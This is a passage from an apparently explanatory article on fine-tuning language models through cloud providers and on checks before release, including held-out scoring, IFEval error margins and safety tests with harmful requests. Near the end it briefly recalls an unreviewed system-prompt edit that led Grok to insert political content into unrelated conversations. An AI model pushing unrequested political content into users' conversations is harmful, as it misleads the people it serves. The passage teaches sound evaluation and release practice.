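- Microsoft, as of June 2026, planned to let existing Azure customers train GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, and to run the results until October 14, 2027. That is nine months longer than OpenAI will run them.
- Amazon added twelve open-weight models to its managed service in March, among them gpt-oss-120b, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).
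- Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and other open-weight models, and lets customers export the trained weights and run them elsewhere.

A company that exports its model's weights can keep using the model after the provider retires it, though newer models will still surpass it. Google's managed training service accepts at most 8,192 tokens per example for most of these models, which may be too few for a prompt with long retrieved documents. The service accepts training data as chat messages, but the guide's sample request to a trained model uses plain text. Customers should check whether the server adds the chat template, because without it even the first live request may not match the training format.

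### Checks before release

Run every check on both the old system and the new one, and decide beforehand how large a drop would stop the release.

The task score should come from questions kept out of training, in the exact format the live system uses. Some of the questions should cover older material, since new facts can displace old ones.

IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and a 2-point drop may be due to chance. Comparing the two systems prompt by prompt, as in the insurer's case, usually gives a narrower margin.

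Developers can test the model on about ten rewordings and layouts that were not in the training data, and report the worst score as well as the average. They can then change the instruction so that the right answer changes, using inputs like those in the training set.

Safety tests should send harmful requests in the format the deployed model uses, including some requests that resemble the training data. If outsiders can run the weights or choose the format, the tests should also cover plain text. A clean result on a small test is weak evidence of safety, because a model that answers 3 per cent of harmful requests has about a 5 per cent chance ($0.97^{100}$) of refusing all of 100. OpenAI ran automated safety tests on its customers' fine-tuned models, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). A company that trains open weights on its own machines has to run these tests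 itself.

The same checks apply when only the prompt changes. Dingler recalls that in May 2025 a single unreviewed edit to the system prompt of xAI's Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. Dingler recommends releasing a new prompt to a few users first and keeping the old one ready to restore. The company should also keep its test questions and scoring code in its own files, because providers retire testing tools as well as models. OpenAI, for example, has scheduled its Evals platform to close on November 30, 2026.
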